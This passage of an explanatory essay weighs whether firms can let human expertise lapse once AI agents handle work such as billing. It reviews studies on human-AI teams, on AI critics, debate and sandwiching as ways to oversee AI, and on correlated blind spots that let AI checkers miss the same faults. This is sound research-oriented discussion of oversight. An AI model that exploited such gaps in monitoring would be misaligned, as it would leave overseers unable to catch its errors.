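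That holds only while the tool is on and works as well as it did in those studies, and the Polish results give some reason to doubt that it will. AI agents also differ from the older tools in how easily people can notice a failure and find someone to fix it. When a car won't start, the owner knows at once and can call a mechanic, because specialists still have the skill. But a billing agent's wrong refund looks just like a right one, and if every firm lets the skill lapse, there may be no specialist to call.

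Another argument for letting expertise lapse is that human judgment can make a good system's answers worse. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out a version that philosophers first applied to human authorities. If a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by simply adopting its answers, because giving your own view some weight risks lowering your accuracy.

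For example, if an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a reviewer who reverses ten out of 100 answers at random will on average spoil nine right answers and fix one wrong one, leaving 82 correct. A reviewer improves the results only if more than half of the answers she reverses were wrong.

Lange nevertheless rejects complete deference, partly because an AI may not have considered something its user knows, and because it shows no hesitation when it is wrong. He would have people follow a reliable AI by default but reconsider in four situations:

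- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- The AI shows a systematic bias or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider.

A billing manager needs no programming skill to remember that the company promised a customer a full refund last week. But somebody has to know the work well enough to notice that the AI keeps making the same error.

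### People, AI, and both together

Researchers can test whether reviewers overrule AI selectively enough to help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than people, and 0.46 better than people alone when people were stronger.

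Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The shortfall in the 2024 analysis did not appear in its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, so finding one again in almost entirely new data is informative. However, the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review, and peer-reviewed experiments often test models that developers have already replaced.

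Results vary widely between experiments. The first two rows of the table come from one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, in which the AI was equally accurate at both tasks. The third is a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the fourth is *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians. The last is *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which people answered questions in teams with AI.

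| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | 16 points above people alone | 76% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |
| Answering questions | Just over a third | Just over half | 82% |

AI alone scored highest on three of these tasks, although its lead over clinicians with AI in the trial with 70 clinicians could be due to chance. The 50 physicians worked from written cases, which leave out examining a patient and deciding what to record. In the question-answering experiment, always choosing the better of the two AIs' answers would have got only about three quarters of the questions right, so people clearly contributed something. They rarely contributed by rejecting both AIs' answers, which happened in 7.7% of cases.

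Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a supervisor who loses her skill can go from improving the AI's decisions to making them worse. If her firm doesn't test her until then, it will wrongly conclude that it never needed her.

Poor results from combining people and AI can also have social causes. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), no worker alone matched the AI's 85% accuracy, and its advice improved everyone's answers. Some workers did better with the advice than the AI did alone. But when others could see how much workers relied on the AI, about a quarter of those who would otherwise have beaten it no longer did.

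In most of these experiments, a person decided after seeing the AI's answer. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. That comparison doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it suggests that the billing company's manager could sensibly set the refund rules and leave the arithmetic to software. She could then lose the ability to calculate refunds quickly, as long as she still knew what the rules should be.

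A mathematical model offers a longer-term argument for full automation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people treat an AI's advice as independent evidence even when it rests on facts they already know. If this overlap is small, the advice helps. If it is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse because people count the same facts twice, and only a stronger AI helps. If it is large, the advice never helps, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions unless people also get better at using its advice.

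None of this shows what happens after a firm removes its experts. The experiments were too short to measure that, and the researchers already knew the right answers or had experts to supply them. A firm that automates a decision needs some other way to find out whether the AI is still right.

### Can AI do the checking?

Another AI can help the supervisor find faults. In *critique*, a second model lists possible faults in the work, and the supervisor only has to confirm them. If it reports that two identical cancellations produce two refunds, the manager can check by sending two. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) found that reviewers preferred AI critiques of code to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The AI critics also reported faults that didn't exist. People working with them reported fewer of these than the critics alone, and caught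 about as many real faults.

In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less expert judge chooses between them. This should help the judge if false claims are harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the AIs could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But these judges could have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. If two AIs disagreed about how payment systems behave, the billing manager might have no quotation to check.

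Researchers test whether such help can replace expertise with a design called *sandwiching*. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the model as sitting between a non-expert, who can't judge its work unaided, and an expert, who can. The non-expert supervises the model using the method under test, and the researchers compare the result with that of expert supervision. In an invented example, if non-experts judge 60 of 100 answers correctly alone and 80 with AI help, while experts judge 90 correctly, the help has closed two thirds of the gap.

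The results so far are mixed. The two studies in *Confirmation bias* found no overall benefit from the oversight methods they tested, although in one study, seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. The paper's reanalysis of earlier, more hopeful work suggests that people succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and it would shrink faster if people were also losing their expertise.

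*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that when checking facts in AI answers, combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. An AI assistant improved people's ratings further, but people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only search results and evidence worked better.

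Sandwiching requires an expert to supply the standard of comparison, which is awkward for a firm that wants to let expertise lapse. After its last payments expert leaves, the billing company can still ask one AI to criticise another, but it can no longer use sandwiching to test whether the criticism is any good.

### When two checkers share a blind spot

The main objection to using AI as the checker is that it may miss the same faults as the AI it checks. If two checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 faults and their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of the 100 faults that got past the first, which leaves ten undetected, or 1% of the total.

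Both checkers might have learned from similar code, so that neither notices when a program lacks a necessary rule, such as the one against refunding a repeated cancellation. If 95 of the 1,000 faults are of this kind, both checkers miss all 95. Each also misses five others at random, but rarely the same ones. Together they miss about 9.5% of the faults, so the second checker adds almost nothing. Each still catches 90% when tested alone, and the firm will discover the problem only if it tests both on the same faults.

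Most real pairs will be somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share *m* of the faults and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)*

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. If the two checkers' misses were as closely related as those models' errors, they would jointly miss about 7.9% of faults. With correlations like those between people, they would miss between 1.9% and 3.7%. (A forecasting error is not the same thing as a missed fault, so these figures are only illustrative.)

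Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often missed the correct answer.

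Using more accurate models may not make their errors more independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated. Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys, since accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. A model can also pick up mistakes by reading another model's answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts a mistake from another source more readily when it resembles the mistake the model was already most likely to make. Catalini and colleagues therefore warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence.

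A person who is a worse checker than an AI can still be a better second checker. Someone who misses half of all faults, independently of the first AI, would reduce the joint miss rate from 10% to 5%, while the second AI in the example above would reduce it only to 7.9%. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and AI judgments can be correlated because both rest on the same literature, data and assumptions. A manager who learned about payments mainly from an AI's explanations may also miss the faults that the AI misses.

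Agreement between two checkers is also misleading when they rely on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues give a medical example that applies equally well to software. In the software version, one change in 1,000 is faulty, and each checker flags 70% of faulty changes and 1% of correct ones. If one checker flags a change, the chance that it is faulty is only 6.5%. If both flag it independently, the chance rises to 83%. But if the second checker just repeats the first one's verdict, the chance is still 6.5%.

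Giving the second checker different evidence is therefore probably more useful than buying it from a different company. The billing company could have one AI read the code and have a simple script compare the refunds issued with the bank's records. The bank's records would show a double refund even if every AI had approved the code.

### Adaptation, better tools and alignment

Mitchell and colleagues answer three arguments that the problem of overseeing agents will solve itself. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan that is still running. They also cite users' complaints of lost concentration and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, and argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

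The difference from search engines is real, but the complaints and the brain study don't show that supervisors catch fewer errors or that the difficulty is permanent. People may adapt if they learn when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that combining people and AI worked better when participants received feedback on outcomes. This partly supports the argument for adaptation, but many supervisors don't get such feedback. A manager who never hears about the double refunds she approved, for example, has no reason to change how she reviews.

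A second argument is that better explanations and logs will give supervisors what they need. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations can mislead and take attention and skill to use. They add that no interface can fix a mismatch between a supervisor's abilities and the work she has to approve.

The evidence on AI explanations has become somewhat more favourable. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format matters too. When physicians read radiology cases, a language model's standard answer raised their accuracy by five percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Either gain could be due to chance, but the choice of format had a large effect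 overall. Better tools may help more than Mitchell and colleagues expect. But these studies measured whether people gave better answers, which can happen simply because they copied a good AI. The studies don't show that people got better at catching the AI's mistakes.

The third argument is that alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want, will remove the need for oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current laws and safety frameworks require oversight anyway. They think agents will always make some mistakes because people's needs differ and conflict. They also argue that developers can't align a model by training it on approvals if tired supervisors approve bad work.

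The legal point shows that firms must have supervisors, but it doesn't show that the supervisors do any good. The point about approvals applies to only one of the ways developers train AI. A better reply is that a well-intentioned agent can still lack facts it needs. For example, an agent trying to bill customers correctly might assume that every month has 30 days. But a more capable agent might ask about this, or discover the mistake from old invoices, without an expert's help. Mitchell and colleagues therefore make a good case for keeping expertise while agents are as unreliable as they are now, but not for keeping every skill indefinitely.

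### What decides a case

The harm an error could do matters most in deciding whether a skill can lapse. A firm also has to consider whether a machine can test the work, whether anyone else would independently notice a fault, whether the work can wait, and how long people would need to rebuild the skill. The table gives rough judgments for three skills, though a particular firm's answers could differ.

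| | Writing billing code by hand | Knowing what customers should pay | Controlling a reactor in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Low before release | Wrong bills, refunds and lost customers | Possibly many lives |
| Mechanical test | Usually possible | Covers only rules that somebody wrote down | Covers only part of the task |
| Independent check | Colleagues, or a comparison with bank records | Customers, but only afterwards | Separate alarms and safety systems |
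| Can it wait? | Usually | Until invoices are due | No |
| Time to rebuild | Weeks or months for an experienced programmer | Longer, if nobody is left to teach it | Far longer than the emergency |

The company can probably let some of its staff stop writing code by hand, but it shouldn't let knowledge of what customers owe lapse, because the tests depend on it. Reactor operators have to stay in practice even though they have good alarms, because there is no time to retrain during an emergency.

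For a skill that matters only when the AI is unavailable, a company can compare the cost of maintaining the skill with the expected cost of lacking it. Suppose keeping a programmer in practice costs $30,000 a year, and there is a 5% chance each year that the company will need her to work without the AI. Keeping her in practice is worthwhile if lacking her skill then would cost more than $600,000. If the company could hold its invoices for a week and pay a contractor $20,000, it should let the skill lapse. If the invoices had to go out that night and nobody else understood the program, the loss might well exceed $600,000.

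A firm may not need everyone to keep a skill. Appiah describes how the US Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigation by the stars after years of neglect, because it feared that an enemy could jam satellite signals. Most sailors will never need the skill, and a few proficient ones may be enough to guide a fleet. The academy could restart the training because the method still worked and people could still teach it. A payments system, by contrast, may change so much in ten years that nobody has ever learned to run the current version by hand.

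Relying on a few experts elsewhere also assumes that firms won't all need them at once. If many firms use the same agent and it fails, they will all call the same contractors, and the one who would have charged $20,000 may be busy.
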